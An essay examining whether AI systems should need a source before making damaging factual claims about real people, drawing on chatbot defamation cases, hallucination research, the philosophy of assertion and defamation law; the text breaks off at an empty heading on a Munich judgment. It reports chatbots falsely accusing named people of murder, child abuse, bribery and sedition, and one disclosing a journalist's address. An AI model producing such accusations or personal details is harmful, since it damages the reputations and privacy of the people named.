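# Should an AI system bear the burden of proof for damaging factual assertions?

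## What would it mean for an AI system to bear the burden of proof?

AI chatbots sometimes state falsely that a real person has committed a crime. In August 2024 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, about himself by name. It answered that his two young sons had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and attempting to murder a third son (reproduced in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons, but the crimes, the trial and the sentence were false. Nobody had ever accused him of anything, according to the complaint that noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy organisation, filed for him with Norway's data protection authority.

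An AI system that bore the burden of proof would make a damaging factual assertion only if it had evidence for it. The term comes from law, and here it means that whoever bears the burden must supply evidence for a claim, or else lose the dispute or withhold the claim. Nobody can judge whether this is a good idea without knowing which statements the duty would cover and how much evidence would be enough.

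### Which statements need evidence

A damaging factual assertion is a statement that someone could check, and that would lower the standing of an identifiable person or organisation if people believed it. "This restaurant failed its hygiene inspection in March" qualifies, but "The soup here is dreadful" does not, because it is a matter of taste.

The definition covers true accusations as well as false ones. In English defamation law, by contrast, the wrong is publishing false information that tends to damage someone's reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person, as Binns and Edwards (2024) explain in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*. A court can find out afterwards whether a statement was false, but an AI system has no such finding to rely on when it is about to write one. A rule for the system therefore has to cover every accusation and then allow the justified ones.

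Opinions fall outside the definition, but calling a statement an opinion does not by itself make it one. Someone who writes "In my opinion the treasurer took bribes" is still asserting that the treasurer took bribes. According to Browning's *Libel by Chatbot?* (2026), US courts ask whether the words could reasonably appear to state or imply an objective fact, whatever the defendant calls them. Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, is not persuaded by scholars who think a chatbot's output can never meet this test because a program that strings likely words together asserts nothing. Browning notes that AI companies advertise their chatbots' scores on bar exams, and that readers' general awareness that newspapers make mistakes has never protected a newspaper from a libel claim. Binns and Edwards add that US technology companies have successfully claimed free-speech protection for automated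 search results, which makes it awkward to argue that automated text cannot harm a reputation. A design rule does not need to settle whether a chatbot can assert anything, because the harm comes from a reader believing the sentence.

Fiction is exempt from the burden of proof when the user has asked for it. Someone who requests a short story about a corrupt mayor knows it is invented. Holmen asked a factual question and received an invented answer, so the exemption doesn't apply to his case.

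An attributed report states that someone has made an allegation, naming who and where, without asserting that the allegation is true: "In a lawsuit filed in Ohio in May, a former employee accuses the firm of falsifying invoices." This sentence requires evidence that the lawsuit exists and contains the accusation, but not that the firm falsified invoices. Attribution gives no general immunity in law, since in England anyone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its original author. It also doesn't help when the model has made it up. In April 2023 the US law professor Jonathan Turley described how ChatGPT had listed him as accused of sexually harassing students, citing a 2018 *Washington Post* article that, as Browning recounts, did not exist.

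### Three things called a burden of proof

In court, the party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. A plaintiff who sues for defamation in the US ordinarily has to prove that the defendant was negligent, but a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A judge enforces the burden of proof after the statement has been published and a dispute has arisen.

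In conversation, the burden of proof is a looser norm. Someone who says a neighbour steals can expect to be asked "How do you know?" and ought to take the remark back if they have no answer. If they refuse, they lose credibility.

For an AI system, a burden of proof would be a design rule that applies before a sentence reaches anyone. The version at issue here is the provenance requirement, under which a system may make a damaging factual assertion only if it has an identifiable source that supports it. Provenance is the record of which document and passage a claim came from, and whom it is about. Engineers could write such a rule into a model's instructions, train the model to follow it, or add separate software that blocks unsupported sentences. If the system has no supporting source, it abstains, meaning it declines to state the claim and tells the user why.

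A statement can violate the provenance requirement without making the model's provider legally liable, and vice versa. A model might accuse someone without any source, and its provider might still win the lawsuit because the plaintiff could not prove fault. Or a model might meet the requirement by relying on a respectable newspaper article that later turns out to be wrong, and in England its provider could still face a claim for repeating the libel.

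Nobody can sue or prosecute a language model. After Microsoft's chatbot Copilot falsely described the German journalist Martin Bernklau as a convicted child abuser, the public prosecutor in Tübingen declined to bring charges, on the ground that no real person had written the accusations (The Decoder, *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*). Any legal burden therefore has to fall on the provider, the company that offers the system to users and can answer for its output. Browning thinks the fault belongs there anyway, since people chose the training data, wrote the algorithms and decided on the safeguards. But a judgment against a provider does not itself change the model. The law can give the company a reason to change it, and the design rule is one change the company might make.

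### Four standards of evidence

The requirement to "hold a source" can be anywhere from weak to strict. Four standards cover this range, each including the ones before it. Suppose a user asks about a local roofing firm, and the system is about to answer that the firm cheated its customers.

1. A source exists. The system can produce a real document that a person could open. A plausible title for an article that nobody wrote does not count. At this level, any page that mentions the firm and the word "fraud" would do.
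2. The source supports the sentence. Someone who read only the relevant passage would agree that the sentence follows from it. A page on which the firm warns customers about fraud by others now fails.
3. The source is reliable and is about this person or organisation. An anonymous forum post fails on reliability. A careful court report about a firm of the same name in another city fails on identity.
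4. The claim can be shown to be true. The evidence would satisfy a neutral person who set out to check the claim, without taking the source's word for it.

The difficulty of meeting the last standard depends on the assertion's wording. "A court convicted the owner of fraud" requires little more than the judgment. If no court has ruled, "The owner committed fraud" may require invoices, bank records and witnesses, which a chatbot answering in a few seconds will rarely have.

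### How a language model produces an accusation

A language model is a program that continues text. It is trained on a huge amount of writing, including books, academic journals and news articles. Earlier ChatGPT models were trained on hundreds of billions of words, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). At each point in the text, the program predicts the next word or piece of a word. The training procedure compares the prediction with what actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more probable. After enough repetitions, the numbers capture which words tend to go together and in what contexts. They can preserve some passages almost verbatim, but the model keeps no record of what it learned from which article.

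To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word given the question and everything written so far, picks a likely one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, and each step depends on all the earlier ones, so an early error affects the rest of the answer. The answer Holmen received opens with a man who "gained attention due to a tragic event". After those words, a death is a likely continuation. After a death in the family, a trial is plausible, and a murder trial in Norway readily leads to 21 years, the country's maximum sentence. This example only illustrates the mechanism. Nobody outside OpenAI can trace what happened in that conversation, and Simone Stumpf, a professor of responsible AI at the University of Glasgow, told the BBC that even people who develop such systems quite often do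 not know why a system gave a particular answer.

Retrieval adds documents to this process. Software turns the user's question into a search, collects passages from the web or a database, and places them in the model's input with the question. The model still writes its answer word by word, but the passages make some continuations much more probable. Engineers call the general aim grounding, which means making an answer depend on documents supplied for the question instead of on what the model learned in training. Retrieval gives the system sources to cite, but it does not guarantee that each sentence follows from them.

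A model can still make errors after retrieving sources. Researchers call false output of any kind "hallucination". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the material given to the model, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with the training data or with reality. If a model summarizes an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine, and writes that the regulator rejected it, the error is intrinsic.

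Cossio also reports a mathematical proof that hallucination is inevitable. For any computable language model, however long it is trained, one can construct a set of questions and correct answers on which the model goes wrong. But the proof allows exactly one correct output per question and counts every other output as a hallucination, so "I have no evidence about this person" would count as a failure just as an invented murder would. The proof therefore does not rule out a model that complies with a rule permitting it to abstain.

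### Four ways a false accusation arises

Lawyers already classify chatbot libels by what is wrong with the finished text. BCLP's *AI & Your Business* (2024), a law firm's guide, lists hallucination, juxtaposition, omission and misquotation, and Browning uses the same four categories. But someone deciding how much evidence to require needs to know how the error came about, because a check that stops one kind of error can miss another.

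Holmen's case is the clearest example of pure invention. The organisation noyb searched newspaper archives for any murder case connected with his name and found none, as The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. Holmen had asked ChatGPT other questions that day, including one about his brother, and noyb concedes that they could have influenced the answer. It has published only the one exchange. It said the story could be reproduced from other accounts but gave no evidence, and The Decoder tried five chatbots without success. Earlier questions might explain why the answer included true details about the family, but not where the murder case came from. The system would have had no document to produce, so it would have failed even the weakest standard, that a source exists.

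Later events fit that reading. OpenAI let ChatGPT search the web when users ask about a person, and according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) the murder story then stopped appearing. This is weak evidence about retrieval in general, because it is one man's case and OpenAI had also changed the model in the meantime.

In a role reversal, an AI system describes someone connected with a crime as the person who committed it. Martin Bernklau had covered criminal trials in Tübingen for decades when, in 2024, he typed his name and town into Copilot to see how the chatbot would treat his articles. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* quotes part of the reply, which described a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau who had confessed in court to abusing children and was "ashamed and remorseful". Other answers described him as an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a swindler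 of widows. Copilot had confused him with defendants whose trials he had reported on. It also gave out his address and telephone number. The accusations disappeared after a data protection official contacted Microsoft, but returned within days.

The usual explanation is that Bernklau's byline appeared on so many reports of abuse and fraud that the model associated his name with the crimes. This is plausible but remains an inference; the article in Nieman Lab says only that the reports were "presumably" in the training data. Copilot also draws on Microsoft's Bing search engine, as the software entrepreneur Bernd Korz pointed out in a television discussion hosted by alugha, so the confusion may equally have come from pages the system had just retrieved. Which explanation is right matters less than it seems for the choice of standard, because real articles contain both Bernklau's name and the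 crimes, and a system that only had to produce a source could have cited one of them. Requiring the source to support the sentence would catch the error, since every one of those articles, read properly, names somebody else as the accused.

Copilot's behaviour after the story broke shows that an AI system can give a true answer while citing sources that don't support it. When The Decoder's reporter asked about Bernklau, Copilot correctly answered that an AI system had falsely labelled him a criminal, but the sources it cited included videos of the Nuremberg trials and of a footballer singing the national anthem.

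Brian Hood's case is similar. In 2005, as chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, Hood discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported it, and criminal cases followed. By early 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, and Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reports that members of the public told him ChatGPT was naming him as one of the guilty. Hood told The Courier, a local newspaper, that the answers ran to five or six paragraphs, some of them entirely correct on names, dates and places, but then described him as having spent 30 months in jail.

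Browning confirms that Hood never sued OpenAI, contrary to many accounts. In March 2023 his lawyers sent a concerns notice, the formal first step in an Australian defamation claim. He dropped the matter in February 2024, citing the cost and the difficulty of proving how many people had seen the answers. By then a newer version of ChatGPT correctly described him as the whistleblower. A search for his name and the scandal would have turned up many real documents. Wilding (2024), a media law specialist, notes that the Supreme Court of Victoria had commended Hood's courage, so a system that checked its claim against the court's words could not have called him a convict.

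An error that merges two people is harder to catch, because each detail can be true of one of them. In 2023 a Bing search for Jeffery Battle, a US Air Force veteran who teaches aviation and calls himself the Aerospace Professor, brought up an AI-written summary. It began with his company, his degrees and his university post. The next sentence, which Browning quotes from Battle's complaint, opened "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison" and gave the crime as seditious conspiracy. The man sentenced was Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name is spelled differently. He was a member of the "Portland Seven", a group that tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*.

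The law professor Eugene Volokh ran the search, got the same result, and wrote about it on The Volokh Conspiracy in *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*. Volokh knew of no other site that linked the two men. Bing's summary had connected them, mainly through the word "However". Battle sued Microsoft in July 2023. No court has ruled on whether the summary was libellous. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the US District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration because Battle had accepted Microsoft's terms of service.

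Bing's summary linked to the Wikipedia page on Jeffrey Leon Battle. The page was real, and it supported the sentence as written, since the sentence used only the surname and a Battle had gone to prison for eighteen years. Only a requirement that the source be about the person being summarized would have stopped the sentence. A check would have to settle who "Battle" is before comparing the sentence with the page. The spelling, the middle name and two biographies with nothing in common were all clues.

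The remaining type is misreading a real source. The system has the right document about the right events but reports it wrongly, for example by turning an investigation into a charge, or a company mentioned in passing into the defendant. Wolf River Electric, a solar company that has sued Google, may be an example. According to Browning's summary of its complaint, Google's AI named the company as a defendant in a lawsuit that the Minnesota attorney general had actually brought against other solar companies. If Google's system was working from reports of that lawsuit, it misread them, and comparing its statement with those reports would have exposed the mistake.

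A reader may be unable to tell whether an AI system misread a source or invented its contents. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, gave ChatGPT a link to a court complaint and asked for a summary. According to BCLP's description of the later lawsuit, ChatGPT responded with a detailed account of embezzlement by Mark Walters, a radio host who was not a party to the case and whom the complaint did not accuse of anything. ChatGPT may have badly misread the complaint, or it may have invented the summary without opening the link. So the requirement that a source exist has to mean that the system has the source's text, not just a web address from the user.

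An article can meet all four standards and still mislead by omission, which the lawyers list separately, because the standards apply to one sentence at a time. Browning gives the example of an article on the manslaughter case against the actor Alec Baldwin that doesn't mention that the case was dismissed. Every sentence could be true, well sourced and about the right man, and readers would still get a false idea of how the case ended.

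Preventing any of the incidents involving Holmen, Bernklau, Hood and Battle would not have required the strictest standard, proof that the claim is true. That standard adds protection beyond weaker ones only when a reliable source about the right person is mistaken, and in that case the error began with a human author.

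## Why should the speaker have to prove a damaging claim?

Suppose a letting agent tells a landlord that an applicant's previous landlord evicted her for not paying rent. Most people would expect the agent to have evidence, rather than expect the applicant to prove she wasn't evicted. One reason is that the agent chose to speak. Another is that the applicant may have no way to prove a negative. She also bears the harm but takes no part in the conversation, so she may never learn why she lost the flat. Finally, the agent can check the story more easily than she can refute it. These reasons are the core of the moral case for putting the burden on the speaker, though the law does not always follow them (a US plaintiff usually has to prove fault).

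The reasons for making the speaker prove a damaging claim are less obvious when the speaker is a chatbot, because it answers only when a user asks. But Holmen only asked about himself, and ChatGPT introduced the murder accusation, so his question can't make him responsible for the answer. The provider chose to offer a product that answers questions about named people, and it can make the product decline some of them. The objection has more force when the user brings the accusation. Someone who wants help writing a review that says their dentist overcharged them is the accuser, and the system is mainly helping with the wording, at least until it adds details the user never mentioned.

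Specific accusations, with a date and a courthouse, are often the easiest to disprove. Holmen could refute the murder story by producing his sons, and Hood could point to a court that had praised him. A person whom a chatbot describes as "linked to bribery" has no comparable evidence, because no document records that someone never took a bribe from anyone. Requiring the accused to disprove claims would therefore protect speakers most when their accusations were vaguest.

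The harm to an outsider is, if anything, worse with a chatbot. Holmen and Bernklau found out because they asked about themselves, and Hood because other people told him. An applicant whose prospective employer asks a chatbot about her may lose an interview without learning why. A single private answer has a lower expected harm than a newspaper libel because it reaches one reader instead of thousands. The Decoder couldn't reproduce the Holmen story, so perhaps hardly anyone else ever saw it. But one reader is enough if that reader is the employer, and the same model answers everyone who asks. The smaller audience doesn't justify making the accused do the proving, since she has less chance to reply to a private answer than to a newspaper.

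The accused often knows the truth better than anyone, as Hood knew he had never been to prison. But nobody consults the accused before the answer appears, so the user or the system has to check it. Users can search the web too, but each of them would have to repeat the work, and they may not realize a claim needs checking, because an invented sentence looks just like a true one. A provider can check with less effort, because it can build a check once and run it on every answer. This doesn't hold for facts that left no public trace, such as whether a builder did poor work in a private house. The customer knows and the system can't find out, which is a reason for the system not to make the claim on its own account.

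### How sure is sure enough?

A burden of proof doesn't require certainty. One way to set the level is to compare what a true statement would be worth with what a false one would cost. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, B the benefit of stating it if it is true, and H the harm of stating it if it is false. Saying nothing counts as zero. Then stating the claim does more good than harm on average when

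p × B > (1 − p) × H

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (H + B) > H, and so

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose a false accusation does 20 units of harm, and satisfying a user's curiosity with a true one is worth 1. The probability threshold for making the claim is then 20/21, or about 0.95. If the claim would instead warn of a present danger, for example that the gas fitter due at the user's house tomorrow has lost his licence, and the warning is worth 5, the threshold falls to 20/25, or 0.80. A claim with a probability of 0.9 is therefore worth making as a warning, with an expected value of 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, but not as gossip, where the expected value is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1.

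An appeal to safety doesn't automatically justify a lower standard, because only the ratio of H to B matters and warnings about danger tend to raise both. For example, falsely claiming that the gas fitter is a convicted rapist might do 100 units of harm, and with B still at 5, the threshold is back at 0.95.

The reasoning predates chatbots. Richard Rudner argued in 1953, in a passage that *Inductive Risk* quotes, that evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted far more confidence that a drug did not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles was sound. Heather Douglas concluded in 2009 that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

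Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Critics reply that a scientist can report a probability and let whoever has to act decide what to accept. A chatbot could likewise say there is a 70 percent chance that a named man took bribes. But publishing that estimate is itself an act, and it can harm him. A landlord with other applicants may turn him down even if the stated chance is only 30 percent.

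AI researchers have proposed the same formula for grading language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends that test instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points. A threshold of 0.9 implies a penalty of 9, and a penalty of 20 implies the threshold of 20/21 from the gossip example. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing was always a better strategy than abstaining. The paper describes basing the penalty on real harm as impractical, because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. Applying the rule only to damaging claims about real people narrows the range of harms, but someone still has to choose the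 penalty.

Engineers can also train the rule into a model. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention 2t − 1, where t is the confidence threshold. An answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so answering scores better than abstaining exactly when p is above t. The model states its confidence with each answer, and the software applies the threshold afterwards. Engineers could therefore use the same model with a strict threshold for accusations and a loose one for film recommendations.

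The formula adds up benefit and harm as if they went to the same person. A patient who takes a risky drug gambles with her own health, and she may accept odds that she could not impose on a stranger. With an accusation, the user gets the benefit (and the provider gets a product that answers more questions), while the person named bears the harm. One response is to give the harm extra weight. Doubling H from 20 to 40 raises the threshold for the gas fitter's licence from 0.80 to 0.89. We can't use the formula to determine how much extra weight is fair, because that is a moral question.

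The formula also assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that claims to which the system gives a probability of 0.95 are true about 95 percent of the time. Suppose a system reports 0.96 for a certain kind of accusation, but only 80 percent of those accusations are true. They all pass the gossip threshold, yet each does 3.2 units of net harm on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that models are often well calibrated after their initial training on text but can lose this in later training. It reprints OpenAI's charts showing this change in GPT-4, a 2023 model, on multiple-choice questions.

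A model can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated about private people. The same paper considers arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that a model can't infer from general patterns. It proves that a calibrated model fresh from its initial training will produce errors at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of such facts that appear only once in the training data. A famous person's birthday appears many times, but an obscure person's may appear only in an obituary. Whether an obscure person has a criminal record is the same kind of fact. Retrieval helps, but the answer's reliability then depends more on the retrieved documents and less on the model's own confidence.

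### Why a high probability may not be enough

Suppose auditors establish that 96 of a firm's 100 salespeople forged customers' signatures, but not which 96. A user asks a chatbot about one of them by name. The probability that she is a forger is 0.96, which is perfectly calibrated and above the threshold of 0.95. The formula therefore allows the system to accuse all 100 salespeople of forgery, including the four who are innocent. Most people would feel that the system isn't entitled to say "She forged signatures", even though it is probably true.

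Philosophers usually discuss this puzzle with lottery tickets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains that if a ticket is one of a huge number and nobody has seen the result, it still seems wrong to tell its owner flatly "Your ticket did not win". Timothy Williamson offers the best-known diagnosis in *Knowing and asserting* (1996). He looks for the rules that define assertion, as the rules of chess define chess, and defends the knowledge norm, under which one must assert something only if one knows it. Long odds don't amount to knowing that a ticket lost. The norm would also explain why "How do you know?" is such a natural reply to an accusation.

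A speaker who can't prove a damaging claim can hedge it, but the hedged claim may do just as much harm. *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996) points out that "It's probably a loser" sounds fine where "It's a loser" doesn't, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes a speaker who falls back on "probably" as replacing the original claim with a weaker one. That works for lottery tickets. "She probably forged signatures" is honest too, but it could still keep the saleswoman from getting her next job. A better answer would report what the auditors found and add that they have not identified her.

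Many philosophers think the knowledge norm is too strict. Someone who tells a friend the time from a clock, not knowing that it stopped days ago, seems to do nothing wrong. On a rival view, the speaker needs only good justification. Experiments on ordinary people's judgments have had conflicting results. Early studies by John Turri favoured norms that require truth, while later ones by Markus Kneer and others found that most participants accepted statements that were well supported but false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the newer work favours the justification view without settling the matter. On some versions of that view, the speaker needs stronger justification when the stakes are higher. A host who vaguely remembers the recipe may say "There is no cheese in this curry" to a guest who merely dislikes cheese, but not to one whom cheese could kill.

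The provenance requirement is closer to this stakes-sensitive justification norm than to Williamson's, since a well-sourced claim can meet the requirement and still be false. But it would rule out the accusation against the saleswoman, because the auditors' report does not support that accusation.

Robert Brandom's account of assertion seems at first to count against requiring speakers to prove a claim before they make it. According to Brandom (2019), in *Asserting*, a speaker who makes a claim authorises others to repeat it and draw conclusions from it, and in return must justify it if someone challenges it. Until someone does, the claim counts as warranted and the speaker owes no evidence. People who repeat the claim can refer challengers to the original speaker, unless that speaker has failed to justify it.

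This arrangement works as long as people with a reason to object can hear the claim. An employer who reads that an applicant went to prison has no particular reason to object, and the applicant isn't there to do so. Since a challenge is unlikely to come later, the system should be able to answer one before it makes the claim. If it names its source, the user also knows where to send further questions, whereas a user who repeats an unsourced accusation can only say that a chatbot wrote it.

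The system also can't rely on withdrawing a false claim later. When a person withdraws a false accusation and apologises, that repairs some of the damage. But when a chatbot withdraws a claim in one conversation, people who read the claim in other conversations don't see the withdrawal. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots also lack the agency and social standing that a real apology requires.

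Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, makes the closest philosophical proposal to a provenance requirement. In high-stakes domains, which include anything that can affect a person's legal status or liberty, an AI system could assert or deny a claim only if it could produce a certificate that the public can inspect and contest. The certificate could be, for example, a set of cited records and an auditable record of the computation. Without one, the system would have to return "Undetermined". Jülich borrows the idea from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement is true only once someone has constructed a proof of it.

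Under Jülich's rule, unlike the threshold formula, raising B never makes up for a missing source, because a probability can be part of a certificate but can't replace one. Jülich also proves a small result about systems that can only answer yes or no. If such a system always answers and always has a valid certificate for its answer, it amounts to a procedure for settling every question in its domain. Nobody has such a procedure for determining who has committed fraud, so an honest system needs a third answer. The proposal's weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as an adequate certificate, and most of the practical disagreement will be about that.

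### Do moral stakes change what the evidence supports?

Some philosophers think the saleswoman's case applies to belief as well as speech. Moral encroachment, as Basu defines it in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, is the view that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified. In a much-discussed example, a woman at a club mistook the Black historian John Hope Franklin for a member of staff. Defenders of moral encroachment would say that her belief was unjustified, partly because of its moral fault, even if most of the Black people in the building had worked there. Sarah Moss and Renee Bolinger tie the effect to the moral features of the actions open to the believer. Basu also holds that a belief can by itself wrong the person it is about, and thinks the two doctrines are best held together.

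Critics reply that whether a belief is justified depends only on evidence and similar considerations. On their view, a rate of 96 forgers in 100 is an equally strong reason to suspect the saleswoman whether the suspicion would ruin her or do her little harm. Moral considerations may affect what people should do with a belief, but not how well the evidence supports it.

The burden of proof doesn't depend on whether moral encroachment is right. Its critics can accept that the saleswoman is very probably a forger and still think it wrong to say so, because saying so is an action. The dispute would matter more for a system that acts on its suspicion without stating it, for instance by moving her down a list of job applicants. If moral encroachment is right, even the unstated suspicion is unjustified.

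### Does a chatbot assert anything?

If language models can't make assertions, it may seem odd to hold them to norms of assertion. The most radical position is that their output has no meaning at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only when produced with certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have.

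In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing things, and that those it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to continue text fails the first condition. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but the model still doesn't assert, because nobody can punish or shame it as they would a liar. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) also denies that present models assert, arguing that they are not cooperative speakers. But it also asks why a computer's announcement over an airport loudspeaker isn't an assertion if the same announcement by an employee is. Marsili suggests that machine utterances fit some conceptions of assertion better than others, which would explain why people's intuitions conflict.

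Most of the argument for the burden holds even if models never assert anything, because the harm comes from readers believing the sentence. A breathalyser asserts nothing either, but that wouldn't excuse selling one that gives false readings. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) treats conversation with chatbots as a kind of make-believe and also compares chatbots to scientific instruments. Treating the conversation as make-believe need not bring every answer under the exemption for fiction, because users who consult an instrument want to learn something about the world, and so does an employer who asks a chatbot about an applicant.

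If the model can't assert, Williamson's norm and Brandom's duty to justify don't bind it directly, which changes who owes the duty. The usual solution is proxy assertion, in which the system speaks on behalf of people, as a spokesperson does, and those people are answerable. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, finds this unconvincing because a learning system's owner may be unable to foresee or control what it will say. The commitment that comes with a statement also holds between particular parties, so a user who receives a false answer has a complaint against whoever gave it, which seems to be the chatbot. Löhr concludes that either chatbots do not really speak or the concept of responsibility must be broadened to include them.

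For damaging claims, this gap looks less serious than Löhr suggests. The strongest complaint usually comes from the person named, rather than the user. That person never talked to the chatbot and mainly needs someone who can correct the answer and pay for the damage. A company can do both. It can't foresee each false accusation, but it can foresee that there will be some, which is enough to justify a precaution. Courts may be moving the same way. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees signs of a trend towards effectively strict liability for companies over statements their chatbots make on the companies' own websites.

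### The case against a strict burden

The most serious objection is that a strict burden of proof protects powerful wrongdoers. A rich company can hide incriminating documents and threaten anyone who publishes them. If AI systems repeat only documented claims, the people best at hiding their misconduct will appear to have done the least wrong.

A language model needs a source partly because, unlike a whistleblower, it has witnessed nothing itself. Hood knew about the bribery because he worked at the company. A model without a source for an executive's secret crimes is guessing, and the same guessing will produce accusations against innocent people. Keeping quiet in such cases loses little reliable information. This reasoning supports requiring that a source exist and support the sentence, but it doesn't support the strictest standard, proof that the claim is true. That standard could keep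 a system from stating well-reported findings about a company because no court had ruled on them. Requiring a reliable source can also exclude too much. If only court judgments and national newspapers count as reliable, the system can't use a careful local reporter's work on a polluting factory.

Another objection is that readers are adults who can judge evidence for themselves. That is a good reason to show them the evidence, including weak evidence with its weaknesses stated, but a bare accusation leaves them nothing to judge except how confident it sounds. Their judgment is also fallible. Jülich cites experiments in which short conversations with language models shifted voters' preferences more than traditional campaign advertising does, and the models' arguments frequently included inaccurate claims.

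The burden of proof should not require documents or witnesses, because victims of harassment often have neither. Their testimony is evidence, and an AI system can report it with attribution: "Two former employees told the local paper that the manager groped them." The burden also applies only to what the system itself claims. If a woman describes what her manager did and wants help with a complaint, the system should help her without first asking her to prove her account.

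That does not help when nobody has published the victim's account. If a job applicant asks a chatbot about the same manager, the system has no evidence to weigh, so it cannot warn the applicant, even with a lower threshold. Human gossip sometimes works better here, since a former colleague may know what happened and be willing to say so in private.

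## Who has to prove what when an AI's false claim reaches court?

Suppose a chatbot says that a roofing firm cheated its customers, and the firm sues the chatbot's provider. Two customers testify that they paid for work the firm never did, two employees testify that the firm did the work, and the judge can't tell who is right. In the United States the firm would ordinarily lose, because it has to prove that the accusation is false. In England it would win on this point, because the defendant has to prove that the accusation is true. German courts also put the burden on the defendant if the accusation is serious enough, and in May 2026 a court in Munich applied that rule to Google's AI summaries.

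Many people falsely accused by AI systems can easily prove the accusation false, as Holmen could. They are affected more by whether they must also prove that the provider was at fault.

### Falsity and fault in the United States

The modern American rules began with *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. A city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued over a civil rights advertisement that got some details of police conduct wrong. Alabama law presumed the statements false unless the newspaper could prove them true in every detail, and a jury awarded $500,000. The US Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a public official must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The official doesn't have to prove spite. The proof of actual malice must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than more likely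 than not. Later decisions extended the actual malice requirement to public figures.

In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Maurice Hepps had to prove that the articles he sued over were false. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* had linked Hepps, whose company franchised a chain of shops, to organised crime, and Pennsylvania law required the newspaper to prove the articles true. The majority accepted that some people would lose because they could not prove that false accusations were false, but it preferred that to a rule that would deter newspapers from publishing true ones.

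The holding in *Hepps* covers only a newspaper writing about a matter of public concern, and the court expressly left open the question of defendants outside the media. An AI system's answer to an employer's question about an obscure applicant may involve neither a media defendant nor a matter of public concern. If so, the Constitution might not stop a state from making the provider prove that the answer was true.

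A closer precedent for such an answer may be *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). A credit agency told five subscribers that a building company had filed for bankruptcy. A former employee of the company had filed, and a teenager whom the agency paid to read court papers had confused the two. The Supreme Court decided that the report was not a matter of public concern, so the builder could recover presumed and punitive damages without proving actual malice. Like many chatbot answers, the report reached a few people with a practical reason to care, and it named the wrong party.

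### Truth as a defence in England

In an English defamation case, the claimant has to show that the defendant published a defamatory statement about them, and that it caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. For a business, that means serious financial loss. The claimant doesn't have to show that the statement is false. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the defendant has a defence if it proves that the statement is substantially true, so minor errors don't matter. A defendant who took care and honestly believed a false statement is still liable unless another defence applies, such as publication in the public interest.

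Under the repetition rule, a defendant who repeats an allegation has to prove that the allegation is true. If a chatbot writes "A local paper says the firm cheated its customers", the provider has to prove that the firm cheated them, not just that the paper said so. Otherwise anyone could spread a libel safely by starting the sentence with "I've heard that". Exceptions include fair and accurate reports of what happened in open court, but a provider loses that protection if its system misreports the hearing.

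Cautious wording reduces what the defendant has to prove. English judges distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate. A defendant who said there were reasonable grounds for suspicion must point to something the claimant did that justifies the suspicion. Other people's suspicions aren't enough.

This is why meeting the provenance requirement would not protect a provider in England. Even if its source is a sound newspaper article, the provider may be unable to prove what the journalist knew.

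### The Munich judgment on Google's AI Overviews

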